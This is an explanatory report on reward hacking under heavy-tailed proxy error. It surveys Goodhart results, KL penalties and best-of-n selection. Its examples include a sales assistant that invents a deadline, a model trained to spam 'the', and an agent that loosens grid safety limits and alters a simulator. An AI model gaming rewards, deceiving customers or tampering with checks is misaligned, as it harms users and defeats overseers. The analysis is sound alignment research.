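# Would rewards taken from real-world metrics carry heavy-tailed error?

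## Rewards taken from real-world outcomes, and what a heavy tail is

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and becomes more likely to take actions that scored well. Its policy is the probability it gives to each possible action in each situation. A language model is a policy because it gives a probability to every reply it could write to a given prompt. Before this training begins, the system has usually learned to behave sensibly by imitating human text, and this starting behaviour is called the base policy.

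An outcome-based reward is a training reward computed from what happens in the world after the system acts, such as a click, an hour of watching, a purchase, or a return visit.

Suppose an online shop runs an assistant that chats with customers and suggests products. After each conversation, a program adds up what the customer spent and uses that sum as the reward. Training then makes the replies that preceded large sums more likely. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, trained a similar assistant on logged purchases from JD.com, a Chinese retailer, but their reward had a narrower range than revenue. The agent ranked a set of products, and its score depended on where it had placed the item the customer bought: 1 for first place, less for lower places, 0 outside the first ten, and −1 for a badly formatted answer. Under that rule, a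 cheap kettle and an expensive camera earn the same reward if they are ranked equally high. In the imaginary shop the camera earns more, so the shop is the more useful example here.

### True value, proxy reward and the gap between them

The shop's owners do not want sales for their own sake. Let us say they want customers who got something worth the money and who will come back. How good an action is by the designers' real goal is its true value, V. The measured quantity that training maximizes in its place is the proxy reward, U. The difference U − V is the proxy error, X, so that

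U = V + X.

This equation requires no assumptions, because any U and V give some X. Only claims about how X is distributed or how it relates to V add assumptions.

Four invented conversations, with true value also put in pounds, show what X can contain:

| Conversation | U | V | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer asks for a kettle and buys a good one | £30 | £30 | £0 |
| The assistant talks a customer out of a part that would not fit | £0 | £20 | −£20 |
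| The assistant invents a deadline; the customer buys a £400 machine and regrets it | £400 | −£50 | £450 |
| An office manager who had already settled on 500 kettles orders them through the chat | £15,000 | £10 | £14,990 |

The third conversation contains an exploit, meaning behaviour that raises the proxy reward without a matching rise in true value. The fourth contains only luck. The assistant did nothing wrong, and yet training will now push it, hard, towards whatever it happened to say to the office manager. (Whether luck of this sort belongs in the tail that the theory is about depends on which distribution one looks at, since customers, products and the assistant's own possible replies can each have a different one.)

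Other sources of reward also have errors, but of a different shape. The best-known alternative is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow requests, collect human preferences between replies and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. A reward model is a learned model that predicts a rating or an outcome and supplies the reward. Our shop could use this method and ignore sales. *E-GenRM* (2026) describes a shopping agent on Taobao, another Chinese marketplace, whose developers did this. They trained the agent on the scores a learned judge gave its replies.

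In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to rewards based on human ratings because raters judge an action before seeing its results. For example, an expert can rate a cake recipe without knowing whether the person who eats the cake will like it. They argue that an agent trained only on such ratings cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. They want rewards "grounded" in the environment, such as profit, sales, visits and likes. They acknowledge that any one of these metrics makes a poor goal on its own, and propose using feedback from users to adjust how the system combines them. This remedy is only a sketch, and proposing it amounts to admitting that the raw signals contain error.

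The third source is an automatic check that an answer is correct. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives the simplest form, a reward of 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. For code, a test suite can serve as the check. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this sort of training, favors such checks wherever a task allows them, because a learned reward model is an approximation and the policy can exploit its flaws. A check can also have flaws if its tests are incomplete, but the damage from any single answer is limited. If true value also lies between 0 and 1, X must lie between −1 and 1. A reward model's score often has no built-in limit, and the amount a customer might spend has no practical limit.

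### What makes a tail heavy

The tail of a distribution is its far end, where the extreme values lie. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the paper from which the question of this report descends, put it formally: X is heavy-tailed if

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

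A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x, multiplied by e^(tx), grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t, however small. The tail is light if the product stays bounded for some positive t. The exponential distribution is light-tailed because its tail is e^(−λx), so the product shrinks to zero for any positive t smaller than λ. The normal distribution is also light-tailed, since its tail falls even faster. The lognormal distribution, which describes a quantity whose logarithm is normal, is heavy-tailed. So is the Pareto distribution, for which the probability of exceeding x falls like x^(−α). The exponent α is called the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail.

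We can compare the distributions by scaling each one so that its median, the value that half of all cases exceed, is 1, and then measuring how often a case is at least 10 or 100 times as large. For the normal distribution, we use absolute values so that every case is positive.

| Distribution | Exceeds 10 × median | Exceeds 100 × median |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (absolute value) | 1 in 65 billion | 1 in 10^990 |
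| Exponential | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 10^30 |
| Lognormal (standard deviation of the logarithm = 1) | 1 in 94 | 1 in 485,000 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Pareto, α = 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 |

If orders followed the exponential pattern, a shop with a median order of £30 would effectively never see one of £3,000. Under a Pareto with α = 2, it would see one every 20,000 orders, which for a large shop is several times a day. In the middle of the table, orders above ten times the median are more common under the exponential than under the Pareto with α = 3, and more common under the lognormal than under the Pareto with α = 2. In each pair, the heavier-tailed distribution makes large orders more common only further out. Heaviness describes how the tail behaves in the limit, so a data set that stops at ten times the median can be misleading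 about it.

The tail index α also determines which averages are finite. The average of X^k is finite only when k is less than α. At α = 1, orders ten times as large are ten times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size adds the same amount to the mean. There are infinitely many such steps, so the mean is infinite. At α = 2, orders ten times as large are a hundred times as rare, so the mean is finite. But the variance depends on squares, and each step adds the same amount to the average square, so the variance is infinite. At α = 3, the mean and variance are finite, but the third moment, which measures skewness, is infinite.

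These infinities also affect finite data. With α at or below 1, the shop's average order never settles, because sooner or later one order outweighs all earlier orders combined. With α between 1 and 2, the average settles slowly, but the usual formula for its margin of error fails because it requires a finite variance. A finite variance does not prove that the tail is light, since the lognormal is heavy-tailed even though all its moments are finite.

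A lopsided distribution also doesn't have to have a heavy tail. Suppose one conversation in a hundred ends in a purchase, and the reward is 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise. The reward's skewness is almost 10, against 2 for the exponential distribution, but the reward can never exceed 1, so its tail is as light as a tail can be. Industry usage blurs this distinction. *OxygenREC-v2* (2026), a report on a product recommender, attributes the noise in its sales figures to "a long-tail-dominated metric". That may well be right, but a noisy, lopsided metric can have either a heavy or a light tail.

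### How to estimate a tail

The oldest tool is a plot of each order's rank, counted from the largest, against its size, with both axes logarithmic. For a Pareto tail, the logarithm of P(X > x) is a constant minus α times the logarithm of x, so the points fall on a straight line with slope −α, whereas for an exponential tail they bend downward.

The Hill estimator replaces the ruler with a formula. Choose a cutoff m, keep the n values above it, and compute

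α̂ = n / Σ ln(xᵢ / m).

With a cutoff of £100 and orders of £120, £150, £200, £400 and £1,000, the logarithms add up to 4.97 and the estimate is 5 / 4.97, or about 1.0. Its standard error is roughly α̂ / √n, here 0.45, so five orders are too few to tell whether the mean is finite or infinite.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, tested these tools on artificial data with a known tail index of 1.5. (They quote the exponent of the probability density, which is larger by one; the figures here are converted to tail indices.) With 10,000 points, their maximum-likelihood estimates, which for continuous data are the same as Hill's, were 1.49 and 1.50. Fitting a straight line to the rank plot did nearly as well. Fitting one to a histogram on logarithmic axes, long a common method, gave values from 0.19 to 0.5. Those values imply an infinite mean when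 the true mean is finite, and the error bars on the fit did not reveal the mistake.

The cutoff above which to fit a power law, the Pareto pattern, is hard to choose because real data seldom follow one over their whole range. If the cutoff is too low, the fit includes points that don't follow the power law, and if it is too high, the fit leaves out useful data. Clauset and colleagues try every cutoff and keep the one where the fitted curve is closest to the data. They got good results with about 1,000 observations above the cutoff. Another method is to plot the Hill estimate against the cutoff and look for a range where the estimate is stable. Kwa and colleagues did this with the scores that one reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts from a chatbot. The estimate never stabilized, and a plot comparing the scores with an exponential distribution curved as it would for a light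 tail.

A fitted α, however precise, does not show that the tail follows a power law. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 points from each of a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and all three samples looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes, so they add two tests. The first generates many artificial data sets from the fitted power law and checks whether the real data lie unusually far from their fit compared with the artificial sets. The second compares the likelihood of the data under the power law with their likelihood under a rival, such as the lognormal. They applied the tests to 24 data sets that people had taken for power laws, from city populations to solar flares. The first test rejected the power law for seven of them. The second ruled out the lognormal for only one, the sizes of web downloads.

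That result is disappointing for a scientist who wants to explain where a distribution comes from, but it matters less here because lognormal and Pareto tails are both heavy. The comparison with the exponential matters more, and Clauset and colleagues could rule out the exponential in all but three of the 24 cases. However, in almost a dozen cases, a power law with an exponential cut-off at the far end fitted clearly better than a pure power law, and a tail with such a cut-off is, strictly speaking, light.

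Every real quantity is strictly light-tailed because it has an upper limit, as a customer's spending is limited by the total amount of money in existence. Reward models have the same problem, since they accept only finitely many texts. Kwa and colleagues sensibly count a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. How large the values must be depends on how far training can push them.

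### The question, and why the answer matters

When a system acts according to its base policy, each action has a proxy error X, which is the outcome-based reward minus the true value. Is the upper tail of X heavy, in the effective sense, over the range that training can reach?

The answer matters because of a safeguard. Developers commonly do not maximize reward alone. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) and *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) both write the objective as

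average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the trained policy, π₀ is a fixed reference policy (here the base policy) and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the base policy. It is the average, over the trained policy's actions, of the logarithm of how much more likely each action has become. If the shop's assistant now gives one time in a hundred a reply that it used to give one time in a million, and otherwise behaves as before, the divergence is only about 0.08. The hope is that an assistant which stays close to its old behaviour stays where sales are still a fair guide to value.

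Kwa and colleagues proved that this hope can fail when X is heavy-tailed, and that it can hold when X is light-tailed and independent of V. In the failure, which they call catastrophic Goodhart, the proxy reward rises without limit while true value stays no higher than under the base policy. The reward models they examined looked light-tailed, but they warned that future sources of reward might not be, because heavy tails are common in the world. Rewards based on sales or clicks are obvious candidates for heavy tails.

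Sales records alone cannot show whether a heavy tail in U comes from V or X, because they contain U but not V. For V + X to exceed some large amount, at least one of the two must exceed half of it, so if both had light tails, U would too. A heavy tail in U therefore means a heavy tail in V, in X, or in both. For a trading program whose owners want only profit, the heavy tail of financial returns is in V, and there is no proxy error. For the shop, the answer depends on how much of the £15,000 order the assistant deserves credit for.

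## How the tail of the error decides what optimization achieves

The KL penalty discourages a policy from moving away from its old behaviour. How well it protects true value depends on how much a small move can raise the proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error has a heavy tail, an arbitrarily small move can raise the proxy reward by an arbitrarily large amount. They use the usual objective, average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence, but the main step of the proof concerns a single distribution and doesn't involve a language model.

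### A large average for a small penalty

Let q be the probability that the error X exceeds some high threshold t under the base policy. We can construct a new distribution in which this probability is c/t, for some constant c, by scaling up the probability of every outcome above t by one common factor and slightly scaling down the probability of every other outcome by another.

The average rises by about c or more. The outcomes above t have total probability c/t and each is worth more than t, so together they contribute more than c. Raising t makes them rarer and larger in the same proportion, and the contribution stays. The cost is

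KL = (c/t) · ln[(c/t) / q] + (1 − c/t) · ln[(1 − c/t) / (1 − q)].

The second term goes to zero as t grows. The first is less than (c/t) · ln(1/q), so it also goes to zero if ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t. By the definition of a heavy tail, q is eventually larger than e^(−at) for every positive a. Then ln(1/q) is less than at, and the first term is less than ac. Since a can be as small as we like, the sum of the two terms goes to zero while the average stays high.

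Suppose the error X has a Pareto distribution with α = 2 and a minimum of 1, and let c = 10 and t = 1,000,000. X exceeds a million once in a trillion cases under the base policy and once in 100,000 under the new distribution. Outcomes above t average 2t, or two million, so the average rises by about 20. The KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.00015 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If X were normal, shifting the whole distribution would raise its average with the least KL divergence, and a shift of δ standard deviations gives a divergence of δ²/2. The same 0.00015 nats would then allow a rise of at most 0.017 standard deviations.

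| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | Rise in the average | Cost in nats | What that cost buys if X is normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 20 | 0.08 | 0.4 standard deviations |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 0.00015 | 0.017 standard deviations |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 20 | 0.0000002 | 0.0007 standard deviations |

Nothing is special about 20. With c = 500,000 and t = 10^12 the average rises by a million, for 0.00002 nats.

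The construction fails with light tails because ln(1/q) grows too fast. For an exponential error with rate 1, ln(1/q) equals t, so with c = 10 the KL divergence stays above 9 nats and approaches 10 as t grows. For a standard normal error, ln(1/q) is about t²/2, and with the same c the KL divergence is five million nats at t = 1,000,000.

To extend the result to language models, Kwa and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the finished text, and that only the model's choices of tokens (words or pieces of words) affect that text. They can then multiply the probability of every reply with an average reward above t by the same factor, and work out the token-by-token probabilities that produce this change. Replies with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so the KL penalty is no larger for the policy than it was for the reward distribution. A chat with a customer fits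 these assumptions only loosely, because the assistant cannot make the customer's turns more likely.

If the true value V is light-tailed, a small KL divergence keeps its average close to what it was under the base policy. So there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward, a penalty close to zero, and almost the same true value as the base policy. This is called catastrophic Goodhart, though the name overstates the result, because a system in this state is no worse than before training.

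### What a light tail guarantees

A standard inequality, due to Donsker and Varadhan, shows why light tails behave differently. For any new distribution and any positive s,

new average of X ≤ (KL + ln E[e^(sX)]) / s,

where E is the average under the base policy. A light tail means that E[e^(sX)] is finite for some s, so a limit on the KL divergence puts a limit on the average. For a standard normal X, the best choice of s gives √(2·KL), the figure used in the table. For a heavy-tailed X, E[e^(sX)] is infinite for every s, and the inequality sets no limit at all.

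The average of e^(U/β) also appears in the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this policy as an exponential tilting of the base policy: each reply's old probability is multiplied by e^(U/β), then divided by the average of e^(U/β) so that the probabilities add up to 1. If U is heavy-tailed, that average is infinite and the division is meaningless. No best policy exists, because for any policy there is another with a higher score.

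A rough calculation shows how large β must be for the penalty to work. Suppose a reply has reward R and the base policy produces something that good with probability q. Tilting multiplies the reply's probability by e^(R/β), so it outweighs all the ordinary replies once R/β exceeds ln(1/q). To prevent this, β must be larger than R / ln(1/q). For the exponential, that ratio is always 1, so any β above 1 is enough. For the Pareto with α = 2, it is 72 when R is 1,000, about 36,000 when R is a million, and about 24 million when R is a billion. Real rewards have a maximum, so some β is always large enough, but a β of 36,000 would also stop the system from learning anything from ordinary rewards of 2 or 3.

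Kwa and colleagues also have a positive theorem. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the true value of the best policy grows without limit as β shrinks to zero. Independence makes the reason short. Since e^(U/β) is e^(V/β) times e^(X/β), tilting acts on V and X separately, and V climbs as if there were no error. If both are normal, with standard deviations of 1 for V and 2 for X, then at β = 0.1 the average of V rises by 10 and the average of X by 40. Four fifths of the apparent gain is error, and the designers still get their 10. (Strictly, the theorem needs tails lighter than every exponential. With an exponential error of rate λ, no best policy exists once β falls to 1/λ, and V stops at whatever it had reached by then.)

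### Picking the winners

Developers can also optimize without a penalty, by accepting only replies whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. Kwa and colleagues show that when the error X is heavy-tailed, the average V of the accepted replies again returns to its base level as the threshold rises. This result assumes that V and X are independent and that V's tail is lighter than X's by more than a factor of t.

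Suppose V is standard normal and the error X is Pareto with α = 2. To clear a threshold of 100, a reply with V = 0 needs an error above 100, and a reply with V = 2 needs an error above 98. The second event is only 4% more likely, so good replies have hardly any advantage, and the accepted replies average about 0.02 on V. At a threshold of 10,000, the advantage falls to 0.04%. If X is instead standard normal and the threshold is 10, an error above 8 is about 80 million times as likely as an error above 10, so strict selection strongly favours high V.

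Best-of-n, the more common version, generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest score. The expected highest value of n independent draws depends heavily on the tail of their distribution.

| n | Normal | Exponential | Weibull, θ = ½ | Pareto, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 10 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 58 | 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 14 | 209 | 1,772 |

The Weibull here has the tail e^(−√x), which is heavy but lighter than any Pareto tail. Increasing the number of draws from a thousand to a million adds 1.6 to the normal's expected maximum and multiplies the Pareto's by 32.

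Best-of-n still changes the policy less sharply than the construction above, because it can make a reply at most n times as likely, whereas the example with t = 1,000,000 made some outcomes ten million times as likely. Zhang and colleagues show that for Weibull-type tails the reward under best-of-n grows only like a power of ln n, and conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. Their result does not cover Pareto tails, under which the maximum grows like n^(1/α). It also stops applying if a policy mixes the two methods. Suppose a policy gives the best of n replies with probability 1/ln n and its ordinary reply otherwise. Its KL divergence stays below 1 nat for every n, but with Pareto rewards the best-of-n replies add about 8 to the average reward at n = 1,000 and about 128 at n = 1,000,000.

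Kwa and colleagues tried best-of-n on artificial distributions with n up to 65,536. They gave V twice the standard deviation of X wherever X had one, so the proxy was mostly signal under ordinary conditions. With a normal error, V rose steadily with n. With lognormal or Student's t errors (the latter have Pareto-like tails), V rose at first, but in five of the six combinations it began to fall around n = 100 or n = 1,000. With a Lévy error, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, V never rose noticeably. The turning points matter more in practice than the limit, because developers do sample hundreds of replies.

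### Useless selection and harmful selection

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, approach the same sum U = V + X through correlation. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They keep only the cases with the highest U and ask whether U and V still go together among them. If the correlation falls to zero, more selection is useless, and they call this the weak form of the law. If it turns negative, more selection does harm, and they call this the strong form. With V and X independent, the tails decide which form appears:

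| True value V | Error X | Among the highest-scoring cases |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Correlation reaches exactly zero; V stays on a plateau |
| Normal | Normal | Correlation fades very slowly; V keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Correlation turns negative; V rises, then falls back |
| Power law | Lighter power law | Correlation approaches 1 |
| Power law | Much heavier power law | Correlation turns negative |

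The negative correlation arises because, under a power law, the higher the minimum an error must exceed, the more it exceeds that minimum on average. With α = 3, an error known to exceed x averages 1.5x. Suppose the cutoff for U is 11. A case with V = 1 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and if it passes, its expected U is 1 + 15 = 16. A case with V = 0 needs an error of at least 11, and if it passes, its expected U is 16.5. So among cases that pass, the one with lower V has the higher expected U.

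El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from the results for power-law errors and a bounded V: it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction of candidates than the ratio of X's standard deviation to V's. If U and V have a correlation of 0.9, which most people would consider excellent, that ratio is already 0.48, so the rule implies keeping at least about half of the candidates. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is this strict because it is based on the worst case among these tails. In their simulation with power laws on both sides, harm appeared only when they kept about one candidate in four million.

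Even the strong form has a floor when V and X are independent. A higher V always makes it easier to pass a cutoff on the sum, so the average V of the selected cases can never fall below the base average. Selection that is too strict throws away gains and goes no further. (This also bears on an odd numerical result for lognormal errors, where El-Mhamdi and Hoang found V rising, falling, and then rising again to a new high. They warn that the computation may be unreliable. If the second rise is real it must be temporary, because the threshold theorem of Kwa and colleagues covers this case and brings V back to its average.)

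### When true value has a heavy tail too

All of this is less settled when V is heavy-tailed. The construction with c/t works on V as well as on X, so a KL penalty then limits neither, and a policy with a tiny penalty can have almost any true value.

Suppose V and X are independent and cases are selected by threshold. If V has the heavier tail, extreme scores come almost entirely from V, and optimization works. If X has the heavier tail, optimization can still raise the average V, so the common summary that the heavier tail wins is roughly right only in the first case. For example, let X be Pareto with α = 3 and V Pareto with α = 3.5, both with a minimum of 1. At a cutoff of 10,000, about 99 in 100 accepted cases are there because of a huge error. About one in 100 is there because of a huge V, averaging 14,000, and these cases alone raise the average V of all accepted cases by 140. As the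 cutoff rises further, the average keeps growing, roughly in proportion to the square root of the cutoff.

For power laws, V returns to its base level only if its tail index exceeds that of the error X by more than 1. This is equivalent to the condition in the theorem of Kwa and colleagues. El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that the correlation is negative for every error with a heavier tail than V, but the constant in their formula has the required sign only when the gap between the tail indices exceeds 1.

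For outcome-based rewards, whether the error or V has the heavier tail matters as much as how heavy either tail is. One argument is that the error should usually have the heavier tail. For example, a fault in a billing system can record a sale of any size, while the benefit to a customer is limited by what the customer can use. A counterargument is that for some goals, such as a trading program's profits, the large outcomes are real. Neither argument settles a particular case without data on V, which designers usually lack.

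### Errors that depend on true value

The reassuring results for light tails all assume that V and X are independent. Kwa and colleagues say that this assumption seems to be violated in practice. It is hard to see how it could hold for an assistant that can raise sales by misleading people, since each such act lowers V and raises X.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. If V and X are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, then selecting for U > m gives an average V of about

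m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

They prove this for cases where V varies more than X, and conclude that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when tails are light. That conclusion depends on the condition, because the covariance c can make a + c negative only when b is larger than a, meaning the error varies more than the true value. Suppose V has a standard deviation of 1, X has a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is −0.75. Then c = −1.5 and the fraction is −0.25, so pushing the proxy up to 10 brings true value down to about −2.5. True value keeps falling without limit as the proxy rises, even though every distribution in this example is normal.

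Milder dependence can also spoil the result. Kwa and colleagues consider a standard normal V whose error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is unbiased at every level of V and exact for the best and worst replies. But a reply with no error passes the threshold only if V itself exceeds it, and as the threshold rises, such replies become far rarer than mediocre ones with a large error. Nearly all the selected replies are therefore mediocre. The paper gives the limit of their average V as 0, but it should be 1, because with a light-tailed error the mediocre replies that pass a high threshold are mostly those with V close to 1. With either limit, average V stops growing, whereas with independent errors of the same size it would grow without bound.

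Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out how soon this kind of trouble starts. They treat answers as right or wrong and give each group its own normal distribution of scores. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger spread, best-of-n first improves and then deteriorates, and its accuracy eventually falls to zero. The turning point is near

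n = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²)].

With means one point apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.25, that is about 3,000 samples. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, it is about 7. Their tests on the scores of real reward models agreed with these patterns. So normally distributed scores don't rule out reward hacking at ordinary values of n.

Heavy tails combined with dependence give the worst results. In a second example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, V is exponential and the error tends to be large when V is close to zero. The error can be light-tailed at any fixed V, and the Pareto tail appears only when all values of V are pooled. As selection becomes stricter, V falls to zero, its minimum, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. At a cutoff of 10, average V is roughly 1/100 for α = 2 and 1/1,000 for the lighter tail, α = 3, so ranking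 metrics by tail weight would put these two in the wrong order.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang go further and construct a case where V falls to minus infinity. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of V, so checking for bias and variance would not reveal the problem. Only the tail index changes, from 4 for the best actions towards 3 for the worst, which gives the worst actions the thickest tails. Strict enough selection therefore favours the worst actions.

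They also simulate a simple recommender whose users come to want what it has already shown them, an effect the designers' metric underestimates. Across candidate algorithms, the metric had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. Of 100,000 candidates, the best by the true goal scored 56,539 on that goal, while the best by the metric scored 986 on it. They say this toy model isn't compelling evidence about practice, but it shows how dependence arises when a system changes the people whose reactions it measures.

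### What two reward models looked like

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model and Starling 7B-alpha, give heavy-tailed scores. They first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The OpenAssistant model's scores looked normally distributed. Starling's were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution and an outlier that could indicate a heavy-tailed one. The test already described, on 16,000 texts from a chat model (Llama 7B-chat), is more relevant because a base policy writes sentences rather than random tokens. Starling's scores on those texts were close to normal, with the longer tail on the low side.

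Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also ran a search that kept changing tokens to raise Starling's score. The chat model would write the best sequence found with a probability of about e^(−1,340). A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would gain 0.026 in reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model. Choosing the best of more than a million ordinary replies would produce the same divergence. On this evidence, Starling's scores do not have the heavy tail that the construction with c/t needs.

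*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) sums up these measurements as showing that current reward models are light-tailed in practice. Two models are thin support for so general a statement, though Zhang and colleagues also report that common open models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences. (The phrase "heavy tail" also needs care here. In *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which rescales scores to lie between 0 and 1, it means that many replies score near the maximum.)

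A more basic limit is that the measurements describe U, while the theory is about X. Kwa and colleagues consider it unusual for a light-tailed U to hide a heavy-tailed X, but it can happen if some replies with ordinary scores do enormous damage. Those replies have a hugely negative V, and therefore a hugely positive X, since X = U − V. Detecting this requires information about V. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes an audit for best-of-n that compares the rank of each score with the true quality of the reply. Unlike a check of the score's tail, this audit needs labelled outcomes.

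Earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimizing hard against small reward models lowers true quality. This should not happen if the models' errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, which would mean that heavy tails were not the main problem in the systems people had studied.

### Would training find such a policy?

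The theorems show that policies with huge proxy reward and a tiny penalty exist, but not that reinforcement learning reaches one. Kwa and colleagues note that such policies are one family among many that score well. They think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence both grow during training, which could let true value grow as well.

Training would probably not find the valuable outcomes, because it can directly reinforce only the replies it samples. In the Pareto example, these outcomes have a base probability of one in a trillion, so a training run that sampled a billion replies would have about one chance in a thousand of including even one.

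This reason weakens when a path of small steps leads into the tail. Kwa and colleagues tested such a case by training a language model with a billion parameters using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They treated a reward model's score as the true value and added an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The algorithm adjusted the penalty to hold the KL divergence near 0.5 nats. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than normal. Later it consisted largely of that word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. So ordinary training can reach the bad outcome even with a working KL penalty. But the experimenters planted the exploit, and a policy can easily discover that using a common word more often raises the reward, so the result doesn't show how often real metrics offer such a path.

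Once a policy has found an exploit, it can gain far more proxy reward by using the exploit more than by improving its replies. Suppose V is standard normal and independent of the Pareto error, and the developers allow 0.5 nats of KL divergence. Using all of it on better replies raises V by 1. Shifting 0.1 nats to the exploit at t = 1,000,000 lowers that gain by about 0.1 and raises the proxy reward by about 9,400. A strong optimizer would keep shifting more to the exploit. Kwa and colleagues therefore expect true value to end near its base level when developers cap the KL divergence, although they argue for this with a toy model and do not prove it.

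Someone reading a sample of replies would probably miss an exploit that occurs once in 100,000, but anyone checking the largest rewards in the training log would see values around two million next to ordinary values of 2. Heavy-tailed errors of this sort are therefore among the easier ones to catch, as long as someone checks those rewards and the outcome is recognizably wrong.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same theorems. They argue that training never produces the exact optimum of its objective, because models have limited capacity, data are finite, and optimization stops early. They count this as a further source of gaps between what developers intend and what they get. Since nobody has characterized these gaps mathematically, they take the strong form of Goodhart's law as the plausible default, and add that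 nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They seem right about the breaking point for most real metrics, but the default is harder to accept, because not knowing the shape of a tail is no evidence that it is heavy. Training that falls short of the optimum may also fall short of the extreme policies that the theorems describe.

### Catastrophe without a heavy tail

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) derive a catastrophe in the everyday sense of the word without relying on heavy-tailed error. True reward always lies between −1 and 1 in their model. They are concerned with an agent that knows its environment well and maximizes a fixed, outcome-based proxy reward.

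They compare two baselines. A policy chosen in ignorance, such as a robot running on random settings, will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A highly capable agent that maximizes a random reward function will reshape its surroundings into something nobody wanted. The second is much worse than the first, and they call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen safety threshold between the two. Their main theorem gives the least information about the designers' preferences that a proxy must contain for a capable agent to stay above the threshold:

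information ≥ (1/p) · KL(threshold ‖ baseline).

Here p is the highest probability, across outcomes, that a capable agent could bring a given outcome about, averaged over the environments it might face. The KL term compares two coin flips, one whose probability of heads is the safety threshold and one whose probability of heads is roughly the value of optimizing a random reward. The factor 1/p arises because any single safe outcome may be out of reach, so the proxy must rank a long list of alternatives correctly.

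With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.001, the KL term is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, a safe proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is feasible. If p is one in a trillion, it needs about 500 gigabytes of pure information about preferences. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be prohibitive in real cases. They describe a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator that would have exposed the risk.

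The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one is good reveals nothing about its neighbours. This makes preferences very hard to convey. Human preferences do generalize, however, and learned reward models depend on that. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by letting whole clusters of outcomes share a value. The bound keeps its form, but it stays large only if reaching a cluster is nearly as hard as reaching a single outcome within it. They argue that this condition is natural for their coding agent, but they assume it rather than derive it.

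Their result for the KL penalty is also more favorable. They prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, that optimizing a proxy with very little information can still beat the ignorant policy if a KL penalty keeps the agent close enough to that policy. For this part they assume finitely many outcomes, so the proxy reward has a maximum. A strong enough penalty then outweighs anything the agent could gain from a rare outcome, which no penalty can do under an unbounded heavy tail.

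## Which distribution has to be heavy-tailed

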